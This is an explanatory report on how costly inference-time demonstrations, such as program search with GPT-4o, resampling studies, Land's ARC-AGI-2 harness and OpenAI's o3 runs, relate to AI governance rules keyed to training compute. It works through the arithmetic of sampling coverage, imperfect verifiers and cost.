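# Costly inference demonstrations and rules that restrain AI training runs

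## What training and inference compute are, and what a restraint rule counts

Training compute is all the computation used to set an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference compute is the computation used to run the trained model on a task. Researchers usually count both in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

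Until about 2024, language models improved mainly because developers increased training compute. Since then, developers and outside researchers have also obtained record results by spending far more to run a model than its ordinary users do. The best-known case is OpenAI's o3 system, which scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles at about $4,560 a task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Such high-inference demonstrations are a problem for restraint rules, meaning the promises, company policies, laws and treaty terms that limit how far a developer may advance AI capability. Many of these rules apply when a training run starts, reaches a certain size, or produces a model of a certain strength. Spending more on inference can produce a record without a new training run, so the best known result may improve without triggering these rules.

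### Where the computation goes

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A standard estimate of the compute, used in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), is 6 FLOP multiplied by the number of weights and the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full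 speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Finishing the example run in a week would take about 48,000 of these chips, and more in practice because chips rarely work at full speed.

Post-training changes the weights further. In one part, the model learns to imitate good examples. In another, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high score. Writing and scoring the attempts can take much longer than updating the weights. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a typical training step lasted about 413 seconds, of which generating answers took about 300, judging them 85, and updating the weights about 10. That experiment exaggerates the imbalance, since a large fixed model wrote the answers and only a small helper model was learning. Still, RL makes training and inference compute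 harder to tell apart. The chips do much the same work as when customers use a model, but the work counts as training compute because its purpose is to set weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calls it inference-during-training, as opposed to inference-at-deployment.

Post-training's share of training compute has grown quickly. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and at most about 14% excluding one small robotics model, and they advised regulators not to count it. A year later, according to reports that Ord cites, xAI used roughly as much compute for RL as for pre-training when developing Grok 4. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of splitting a given compute budget between pre-training and RL on small models. It also found a shift toward RL, whose best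 share rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights as the budget grew.

Inference normally doesn't change the weights. It takes about 2 FLOP per weight for every token the model reads or writes, so the 100-billion-weight model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Its training run uses as much compute as 45 billion such answers. Suppose someone runs the model on 100 hard problems, with 1,000 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt. Each problem then takes 50,000 times as much compute as the short answer, and the whole exercise takes 10^21 FLOP, about one nine-thousandth of the training run. (The formula omits some extra computation for long texts.) Under a rule that simply added inference to training compute, the exercise would barely change the total, even though it uses an extraordinary amount of compute per problem.

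### Three ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. Before it answers, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step can build on or correct earlier ones. Developers often offer the amount of reasoning as a setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores for Anthropic's model at two such settings. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles in the o3 case, the model scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort. On the older puzzles, it scored 97.5% at both. These results fit the pattern in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, where scores typically flatten as reasoning time grows.

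Someone with money left over can also draw many answers to the same problem and submit one, which is called best-of-n sampling. If a model answers a problem correctly one time in twenty, there is a 40% chance that ten independent samples contain at least one correct answer, and a 92% chance that fifty do (1 − 0.95^50). The average of this probability over a set of problems is called coverage, or pass@k. Real samples are less independent, because a model that has misread a problem tends to misread it again. Coverage only helps if something picks out the correct answer. A proof checker or a unit test for a computer program can do that reliably. Unless the wrong answers all differ from one another, a majority vote would probably fail here, because nineteen answers in twenty are wrong. OpenAI's more expensive o3 configuration used 1,024 samples per task, while the cheaper one used 6.

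The remaining way is to put the model inside a harness, software that calls it repeatedly, manages its memory and tools, and controls how its outputs are used. Some harnesses use the model to search through options. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used its network thousands of times before each move to explore possible continuations. Ord gives its final Elo rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Under the Elo formula, a player rated that far below its opponent would win about one game in 200,000. Other harnesses run many copies of a model as agents, which act in several steps and pass work to one another. Fifty agents that each make 200 calls of 2,000 tokens use 20 million tokens on one task.

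A better harness, the software around a model, does not always cost more, so it is harder to infer a model's capability from the budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games in the same series of tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort, in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. At a lower effort setting, it scored 99.9% for $19,000 in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher with fewer output tokens after the company turned on compression. Part of such a gain comes from the harness, not from training or a larger budget.

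### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

Several of the demonstrations use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not met before. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill enclosed shapes or continue a pattern past an obstacle. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and people need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The corpus has 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and two held-back sets of 100, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes. One held-back set, called "semi-private", is for testing commercial models whose developers do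 not release them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.5%, so the test no longer separates the strongest models from one another, but its results are still a good record of what a given score once cost.

### Why restraint attached to training runs

Training runs were a practical thing for lawmakers and safety-minded developers to limit, partly because there were few of them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes a period when "a few large laboratories ran a few very long computations", and these set the frontier. Large runs are also expensive, so a rule that targets them applies to rich companies and spares universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is detectable and excludable,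 meaning that a government can notice large concentrations of chips and can deny chips to someone because so few firms make them.

Timing also mattered, because developers have to plan large runs and can estimate the FLOP beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. A rule based on training compute can therefore require precautions before the model exists, such as protecting the weights against theft. A rule based on test scores can't do this, because there are no scores until someone has built and tested the model.

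This mattered mainly because training compute also tracked capability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. Heim and Koessler reasoned that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They called training compute a very crude proxy for risk because every link is imperfect, and they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. They also foresaw that pre-training might become less important, but expected any such shift to be gradual. In September 2024, the month after the latest version of their paper, OpenAI presented o1, a reasoning model whose score on a mathematics test rose with both the compute used for RL and the compute used to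 answer.

Counting training runs also had weaknesses in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, with no independent technical check. The final run that produces a named model accounts for only a small part of a company's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took up the rest. The estimates are in dollars and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that counting only final runs would miss most of the computing used in research and development, as well as any used later to run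 the finished model.

Heavy use of inference makes training compute a weaker guide to a model's capability. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. He adds that current methods often reach a plateau, and that the most capable systems will probably still come from large training runs. On that view, a training threshold still covers the most likely sources of danger but misses some results that matter.

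### Three senses of advancing the frontier

Whether a costly demonstration breaches a promise "not to advance the frontier" depends on what "frontier" means. The frontier is the highest capability any system has shown by a given date, but people disagree about whether "system" means the model alone or the model with its harness and budget.

In the narrowest sense, a developer advances the frontier by training a stronger model. The advance is in the model's weights and happens even if the developer tells nobody. A rule based on training fits this sense well.

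In a broader sense, anyone who gets a better result from any system advances the frontier. A university group that solves an open problem by spending $50,000 to run a year-old commercial model has advanced it without training anything. This is the natural meaning for someone who worries about what AI can accomplish in the world, such as finding a flaw in widely used software, because the flaw is real even if it cost a great deal to find.

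A demonstration can also advance what others know. Denain and Wu list several ways a lagging company can save on experiments, one of which is to learn that something is possible and concentrate its efforts there. ARC Prize drew a similar lesson from o3, calling the result a clear confirmation that guided search at the time of answering was a powerful approach. This kind of advance depends more on publication than on the size of the record. Rivals may learn more from a modest score published with a full description of the method than from a spectacular score without one, and they learn nothing from a success kept secret. People who support restraint because they fear a race between developers have the most reason to care about this kind of advance, but a limit on training compute does not address it.

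### Four questions for each case

To place a demonstration among these senses, it helps to establish the same facts each time.

1. **Did any weights change?** If a developer trained the model specially for the test, or let it learn while it worked on a task, the demonstration includes training, whatever its announcement emphasises. If not, it is a case of elicitation: it draws out an ability that the trained model already had.
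2. **Did the result beat the best known?** The comparison has to include every earlier system, and people where they have done the task. A model can easily beat its own earlier score and still trail a rival.
3. **How much of the gain came from inference?** The cleanest evidence is one model in one harness at two budgets. A new model with a large budget, set beside an old model with a small one, mixes the effects of training and spending.
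4. **What did it cost?** ARC Prize reports cost alongside scores because brute-force search could eventually solve its puzzles, given unlimited resources. Chollet takes a similar line on harnesses in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he accepts different settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Dollar figures need some care, since they usually reflect list prices, which can fall while the computation stays the same. They do allow a comparison with human labour: ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 for each ARC-AGI puzzle.

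## Outside researchers who set records with models they did not train

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of small computer programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, and submitted the output of programs that fitted the puzzle's examples. He scored 43%, while GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly. He had no part in training GPT-4o and changed none of its weights. Much stronger models have since surpassed his score, but people without training runs of their own continued to set records in a similar way, including on ARC-AGI-2 in the winter of 2025–26.

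### Program search with GPT-4o

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe the search in *ARC Prize 2024*. Greenblatt's harness showed GPT-4o a puzzle's example pairs and asked for a Python program that would turn each input grid into its output grid. It repeated the request many times, and the programs differed because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. A code interpreter ran every program on the example inputs and compared the results with the known outputs. The harness sent the most promising failures back to GPT-4o, which tried to fix them. It then chose the programs that best reproduced the examples and ran them on the test grid. The rules allow two attempts per test grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 2,048 programs per puzzle.

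The examples made this practical because they work as a partial verifier that takes almost no compute to run. They rule out any program that fails on one of them, but a program that fits them all may still fail on the test grid. If the blue shape is the largest in every example, "move the blue shape" and "move the largest shape" both fit, but they can give different outputs on the test grid.

ARC Prize checked Greenblatt's result itself. Its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists 42% on the public evaluation puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones, against 9% and 5% for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. The size of the record depends on the test set. The best earlier score, 33%, was on the fully private set, which Greenblatt could not attempt because the private competition allows no internet access and therefore no rented models. The winner of the 2020 competition, a brute-force program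 search with no language model, scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private set, so Greenblatt led it by 3 points on the first and 26 on the second.

In the same exercise, ARC Prize found that its sets were not equally hard. It suggested several reasons, including that the answers to the public puzzles are on GitHub and end up in language models' training data. The semi-private comparison is probably fairer, although with only 100 puzzles, a score of 43% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is much firmer, because sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between 5% and 43%.

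Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time Greenblatt doubled the number of programs. Chollet and colleagues estimated that his approach would reach 85%, the prize's target, at around 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles. Going from 2,048 programs to 100 million takes nearly sixteen doublings and would add 42 points, or less than 3 points per doubling. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score is meaningful only alongside a compute budget.

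Jeremy Berman did better with a different search that used fewer programs. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 he reached 53.6% on the semi-private set with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% by itself. His system tested a batch of programs on the examples, kept the best, had the model write variations on them, and repeated this while deliberately keeping some variety in the pool. It wrote at most 500 programs per puzzle, about a quarter of Greenblatt's number. The underlying model was also better, so Berman's gain can't be credited to the search alone. ARC Prize announced his record on 18 December. Two days later, an announcement quoted by Willison (2024) reported a score of 75.7% for OpenAI's o3-preview.

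The 2024 competition also suggests that budget alone does not explain high scores. Entrants on the public leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on a run, about a thousand times what the private competition allowed, yet the top score was 53.6% on the public leaderboard and 55.5% in the private competition. However, the strongest teams in the private competition retrained a small model on each puzzle's examples, so their results involve changes to weights that Greenblatt's and Berman's do not.

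### Why more samples help, and why they help slowly

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a task in one sample. If samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred samples have a 63.4% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.99^100), and a thousand have a 99.996% chance. If GPT-4o had had a 1% chance of solving each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with a single program, 2,048 programs would almost always have included a correct one.

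Real tasks vary in difficulty, and this slows the average down. Take 100 tasks in four groups of 25. In one group the model succeeds on 3.6% of samples, in the next on 0.36%, then 0.036%, then 0.0036%. The average chance is still 1%, but coverage grows quite differently:

| Samples per task | Coverage if every task has a 1% chance | Coverage of the four mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
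| 10 | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 57.8% |
| 10,000 | almost exactly 100% | 81.9% |

At 100 samples, the model has solved 97% of the easiest group, so most further samples on that group are wasted. It has solved 30% of the second group and hardly any of the other two. After that, each tenfold increase in samples lets it solve roughly one more group's worth of problems, which adds about 25 points. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, the score is close to the straight line Greenblatt found.

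This happens in general because coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^k, rises by less and less as p rises. A task with p above average therefore gains less coverage than one equally far below average loses, so coverage over a mixed set can never be higher than over a uniform set with the same average p. A single-sample score also predicts very little about what a large budget will achieve, since two models can both score 1% at one attempt and be 42 points apart at a thousand.

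### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured these curves on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Nobody knows p directly, so they estimated coverage from a finite batch. If C of N recorded samples are correct, the chance that k samples drawn from the batch include at least one correct answer is

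1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

and the average of this over all problems is pass@k. With one correct answer in ten samples and k = 5, it comes to 50%.

Brown and colleagues got their most striking result on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source projects on GitHub. The model has to edit one file, and the edit has to pass the project's unit tests. They used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model that they did not train, in an existing harness that let it read and edit the code. Each attempt was a complete session in the harness. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 15.9%. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one passing solution for 56%. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

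Each session with the DeepSeek model cost $0.0072, so 250 sessions cost about $1.80 per problem, or $540 for all 300 problems. In the same harness, five DeepSeek sessions per problem solved 29.6% of the problems, compared with 24.0% for one GPT-4o session at $0.13 and 26.7% for one Claude 3.5 Sonnet session at $0.17. A demonstration can use hundreds of times more inference than normal and still cost little if the model is cheap enough.

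The comparison between 56% and 43% is uneven. The 43% system submitted one answer per problem, while the 56% is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of 250 attempts succeeded. The same unit tests both identified the successful attempts and graded them. A programmer with a newly reported bug would not usually have those tests, and would have to choose among 250 proposed edits. The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same solution for 11.3% of the problems, which favors repeated attempts, though Brown and colleagues found similar curves after removing these problems.

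Their mathematics results show how far coverage can exceed a usable score. On problems from the MATH set, the coverage of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. They then tried to choose an answer without looking at the solutions, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. With the same hundredfold increase in samples, the most that any of these methods improved was 0.9 points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting misses correct answers that are rare, and the reward model was evidently not good enough to find them.

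Brown and colleagues also fitted a formula to their curves in which coverage is approximately exp(a·k^b), where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. Both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The fit is good for most tasks but visibly poor for one set of formal proofs, so the formula is a rougher guide than the corresponding laws for training. They also found that, within one model family, the curves of weak and strong models have about the same shape, but the weak model's curve is shifted towards larger numbers of samples. To raise coverage from, say, 20% to 40%, both need to multiply their samples by about the same factor, but the weak model has already used many more to reach 20%.

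### What an imperfect verifier does

Unit tests, like the examples in an ARC puzzle, sometimes pass a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) that this limits the accuracy resampling can reach, however large the budget.

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, and let f be the chance that it is wrong but passes the verifier anyway. If someone keeps sampling until an answer passes, that answer is correct with probability p / (p + f). Taking more samples makes it more likely that some answer passes, but doesn't change this probability. With p = 10% and f = 5%, two in three accepted answers are correct, so more sampling can't match a stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt. On a hard task with p = 0.1% and f = 1%, only one in eleven accepted answers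 is correct.

To see how often this matters, the three researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each exercise has a few unit tests, and an extended version of each set has many more. The researchers let models sample programs against the original tests, then used the extended tests to grade the programs that passed. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

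Weaker models produced more false positives, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some models were so unreliable that even infinitely many samples would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by wrong answers. When they assumed that an accepted but faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. Later attempts are worse because a model solves the easy exercises early, and a wrong program is most likely to be accepted on the exercises that remain.

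These numbers come from old models and simple exercises, and a small group of exercises with poor tests accounts for most of the effect. For some models the best number of attempts was much higher, and the researchers could not identify why. The ceiling of p / (p + f) follows from arithmetic, but it applies only if the verifier accepts some wrong answers, which a proof checker does not, and the system takes any answer that passes. A system that compares several passing answers and chooses well between them can do better.

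This affects which results count as records. Greenblatt used the examples to select programs, which were then graded on a hidden grid, so the 43% that ARC Prize reported already counts false positives as failures. In the SWE-bench Lite case, the same tests were used for selection and grading, so the 56% still includes any false positives. The 43% is therefore a score that someone achieved, while the 56% is an upper limit on what a user of the same model could have achieved with a perfect selection method.

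### Whether the ability was already there

Greenblatt did not change the model's weights, so his result counts as elicitation of an existing ability. People disagree about when this description applies. A model that solves a task once in 2,000 attempts does not obviously "have" the ability. The same problem arises with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights but may only elicit an ability the model already had.

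*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. The base models already sometimes produced the reasoning that the trained models used, and the range of problems a model could solve at all often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, however, added new patterns of reasoning.

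On this account, reinforcement learning mostly reduces the number of samples needed to get a given answer. The trained model gives on the first try an answer that the base model would give only occasionally. Sampling and reinforcement learning would then be two ways to draw out abilities the model gained in pre-training, and someone who defines the frontier by what models are able to do would have to date the advance to the pre-training run.

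One objection is that base models may be guessing. Thousands of attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number will hit that answer even if none of them contains valid reasoning. In 2024, Brown and colleagues checked for this by reading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chains of thought that ended in a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. More than 90% were sound. Of the 15 from the hardest problems, where at most one sample in ten was correct, 11 were sound and 3 belonged to a problem with a mistake in its answer key. Pure luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for correct answers to easy word problems. The check is weaker evidence about competition mathematics, where a chain has more places to go wrong.

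A more basic difficulty is that coverage at a large enough k cannot show that a model already had an ability, because a model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, will eventually write the answer to anything. Whether an ability was "already there" therefore depends on how many samples one is prepared to count. Under the coverage formula, training that raises the chance of success on a task from 1% to 50% replaces about 69 samples and a perfect verifier, which almost anyone could afford. Training that raises it from one in a billion to 50% replaces about 690 million samples. Nobody could have elicited the ability in the second case, so "elicitation" is the wrong word for what the training did. Brown and colleagues also found an extreme case, in which none of the eight small Pythia models they tried solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

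Later work has questioned whether the 2025 finding holds for reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used synthetic problems to control what the model had seen before. It found that reinforcement learning raised coverage at 128 samples, but only where pre-training had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

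The evidence so far suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training recipe, and perhaps on its scale. Academic experiments use far less reinforcement learning than xAI reportedly did for Grok 4, so a finding that short training runs mostly reduce the number of samples needed may not hold for the largest runs. It is safest to report a result like Greenblatt's together with the resources it required. GPT-4o could solve about 43% of these puzzles for someone who could generate 2,048 programs per puzzle and test them easily, but most people who used GPT-4o in 2024 could do neither.

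### ARC-AGI-2 and rented models

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to be less open to brute-force search, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each task. Outside researchers soon applied the methods of 2024 to it. Berman scored 29.4% by having xAI's Grok 4 evolve instructions in English instead of Python programs, and Pang scored 26.0% with a program search. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists both results. It also lists their scores on ARC-AGI-1, 79.6% for Berman and 77.1% for Pang, whose system cost an estimated $2.56 a task on that benchmark.

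Poetiq, a start-up, went much further in the last weeks of 2025. Its system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on the semi-private set at $30.57 a task. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported the score after ARC Prize verified it in December. The previous best was 45%, at $77.16 a task, from Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own high-inference setting. Poetiq thus got a higher score from Google's model than Google had, for 40% of the price. ARC Prize named Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6% and $2.20 a task, as the best commercial model it had verified by then. Gemini 3 Pro by itself presumably scored no more than that, so the gain from Poetiq's harness and budget would be 16 points or more.

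The gap between low-budget and high-budget entries had also grown. The two kinds scored equally well in 2024, but in the 2025 competition the best system under strict compute limits scored 24% at $0.20 a task, less than half of Poetiq's score.

Poetiq then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, X-High, and reported 75% on the public set for under $8 a task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at that setting, but on the semi-private set, so the 22-point difference is only a rough guide to the harness's effect. The Decoder warned that high scores on public puzzles may partly reflect memorization. Poetiq also had to adjust the harness's prompt and code for the new model.

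The most fully documented of these systems is the work of one person. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 a task, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it on 3 February 2026. GPT-5.2 at X-High, which did most of the work, cost $1.90 a task alone. Land's system therefore gained 20 points for about twenty times the price. (The paper's abstract sets it beside a 54.0% score for Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model. The paper's own table credits that score to Poetiq.)

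Land's system produces up to 29 candidate answers per test grid. Twenty-one come from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The models produce some candidates from the puzzle as text, some from a picture of it, and some by writing programs. This variety addresses a weakness in the coverage formula, which assumes independent samples. A model that misreads a grid as text may find the pattern when given a picture. In one puzzle, 7 of 10 picture-based candidates were right, against 1 of 8 text-based ones and none of the 11 programs.

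If the first eight candidates agree, the system stops, which happened on 37 of the 167 test grids in the public set. The shared answer was right on 36. Otherwise, the system generates all 29 candidates and passes them, with the full reasoning behind each, to three more copies of GPT-5.2 that act as judges. Each judge names two answers, and the two with the most points become the submission. On one puzzle, twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another. Only one candidate was correct, and the judges included it.

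Land published the complete record of the public run, so readers can see where the points came from. At least one candidate was correct for 86% of the test grids, and the system solved 77%. Choosing among candidates lost far fewer correct answers than it had for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2024, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. The judges contributed only a small part of the gain, since submitting the two most common answers without them would have solved about 72%. Generating many different candidates produced most of the improvement and accounted for 87% of the cost.

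Land cautions that each score comes from a single run and that he tuned the system on the public puzzles. The dollar figures are also a poor measure of computation. The public run cost $19.69 a task, half as much as the semi-private one, and Land attributes the difference to failed requests. Even in the public run, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. But a blind run on ARC-AGI-1, which he had not used in development, scored 94.5% at $11.40 a task, so the method was not just fitted to one set of puzzles.

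The complete public run cost about $2,400. For roughly that much, Land, an independent researcher, raised the best verified score by almost 19 points using models from three companies whose only role was to sell access to them. The record would still have fallen if any of the three had promised not to train a stronger model and kept that promise. Such a result by an outsider is also hard to foresee when a model is trained. Land developed the design on earlier models during the autumn of 2025 and put GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 into it in December.

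Such a lead may not last long. Land wrote that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and he expected any fixed harness to add less as models improved. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had far surpassed his score without his harness.

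## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI in December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, and ARC Prize presented its scores on ARC-AGI-1 during the broadcast. The result became known for its cost, but it differs from Greenblatt's and Land's work in more than scale. They rented models that other people had trained for general use, whereas OpenAI had just trained o3, partly on ARC puzzles, and also paid for an enormous number of samples. Most of o3's lead over earlier systems therefore combines the effects of training and inference spending. The published figures isolate the effect of spending only in the gain of about 12 points from the smaller budget to the larger one.

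### The test

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles. At OpenAI's direction, it ran o3 at two settings, one with 6 samples per puzzle and one with 1,024. Dividing the reported number of tokens by the number of samples gives the average length of a sample.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Minutes per puzzle |
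|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 | 1.3 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 | 13.8 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 | not given |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 | not given |

Even with six samples, o3 scored 75.7%, 22 points above the public leaderboard's previous best, Berman's 53.6%. ARC Prize also noted that a large ensemble of low-compute entries to its private competition could reach 81% on the fully private set. The comparison is loose because o3 was scored on a different set, but it leaves some doubt about whether 75.7% beat the best that anyone could have assembled at the time. There is much less doubt about the 87.5% that o3 scored with a larger budget. That score also passed the prize's 85% target, but OpenAI could not claim the prize because it requires an efficient, open-source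 system.

### What 170 times the compute bought

In both semi-private runs, a sample averaged about 56,000 tokens, so OpenAI spent the extra compute on more samples rather than longer ones. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calculated in a thread that each attempt at a puzzle filled about 137 pages and that the 1,024 attempts at a single puzzle came to 43 million words, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* (Ord, 2025). The time per puzzle grew only about elevenfold, presumably because many samples ran in parallel.

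Roughly 170 times the compute halved o3's error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The score rose by an average of 1.6 points per doubling of compute, over seven and a half doublings. Greenblatt gained nearly 3 points per doubling with GPT-4o, but he started from a much lower score, and gains usually shrink as a score nears 100%. If another 170-fold increase halved o3's errors again, the score would reach about 94%, and each puzzle would cost about $780,000 at ARC Prize's current price.

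The 12-point difference on the semi-private set is unlikely to be luck, even with only 100 puzzles, because the error rate also halved on the public set, from 17.2% to 8.5%, over four times as many puzzles. The public runs are a less reliable measure of how much extra inference compute helps, though, because samples in the larger run were only half as long. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has explained why. Compute therefore rose about 86-fold on the public set. ARC Prize describes the increase as roughly 172-fold, which is correct only for the semi-private runs.

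The value of the extra samples depends on how OpenAI chose among them. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that the system submitted the most common answer. More samples improve this kind of vote when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and one wrong answer in 30%, while its other answers are all different. The right answer wins about 60% of votes with six samples and almost all votes with 1,024. If the shares were reversed, more samples would make the wrong answer more likely to win. On Ord's account, then, spending more on samples can't raise the score past a certain limit, and 87.5% may be close to it.

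Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report on the test, guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while another model rated how promising they were. He called this speculation, and his report does not describe how OpenAI picked the final answers.

### Three prices for the same tokens

ARC Prize's dollar figures are estimates, because o3 was not on sale and OpenAI did not disclose what the runs cost. ARC Prize calculated each estimate by multiplying the number of tokens by the list price of an OpenAI model. It has twice changed the price it uses, which changed the estimated cost per semi-private puzzle.

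| Estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025, at o1-pro's price | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025, at o3-pro's price | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

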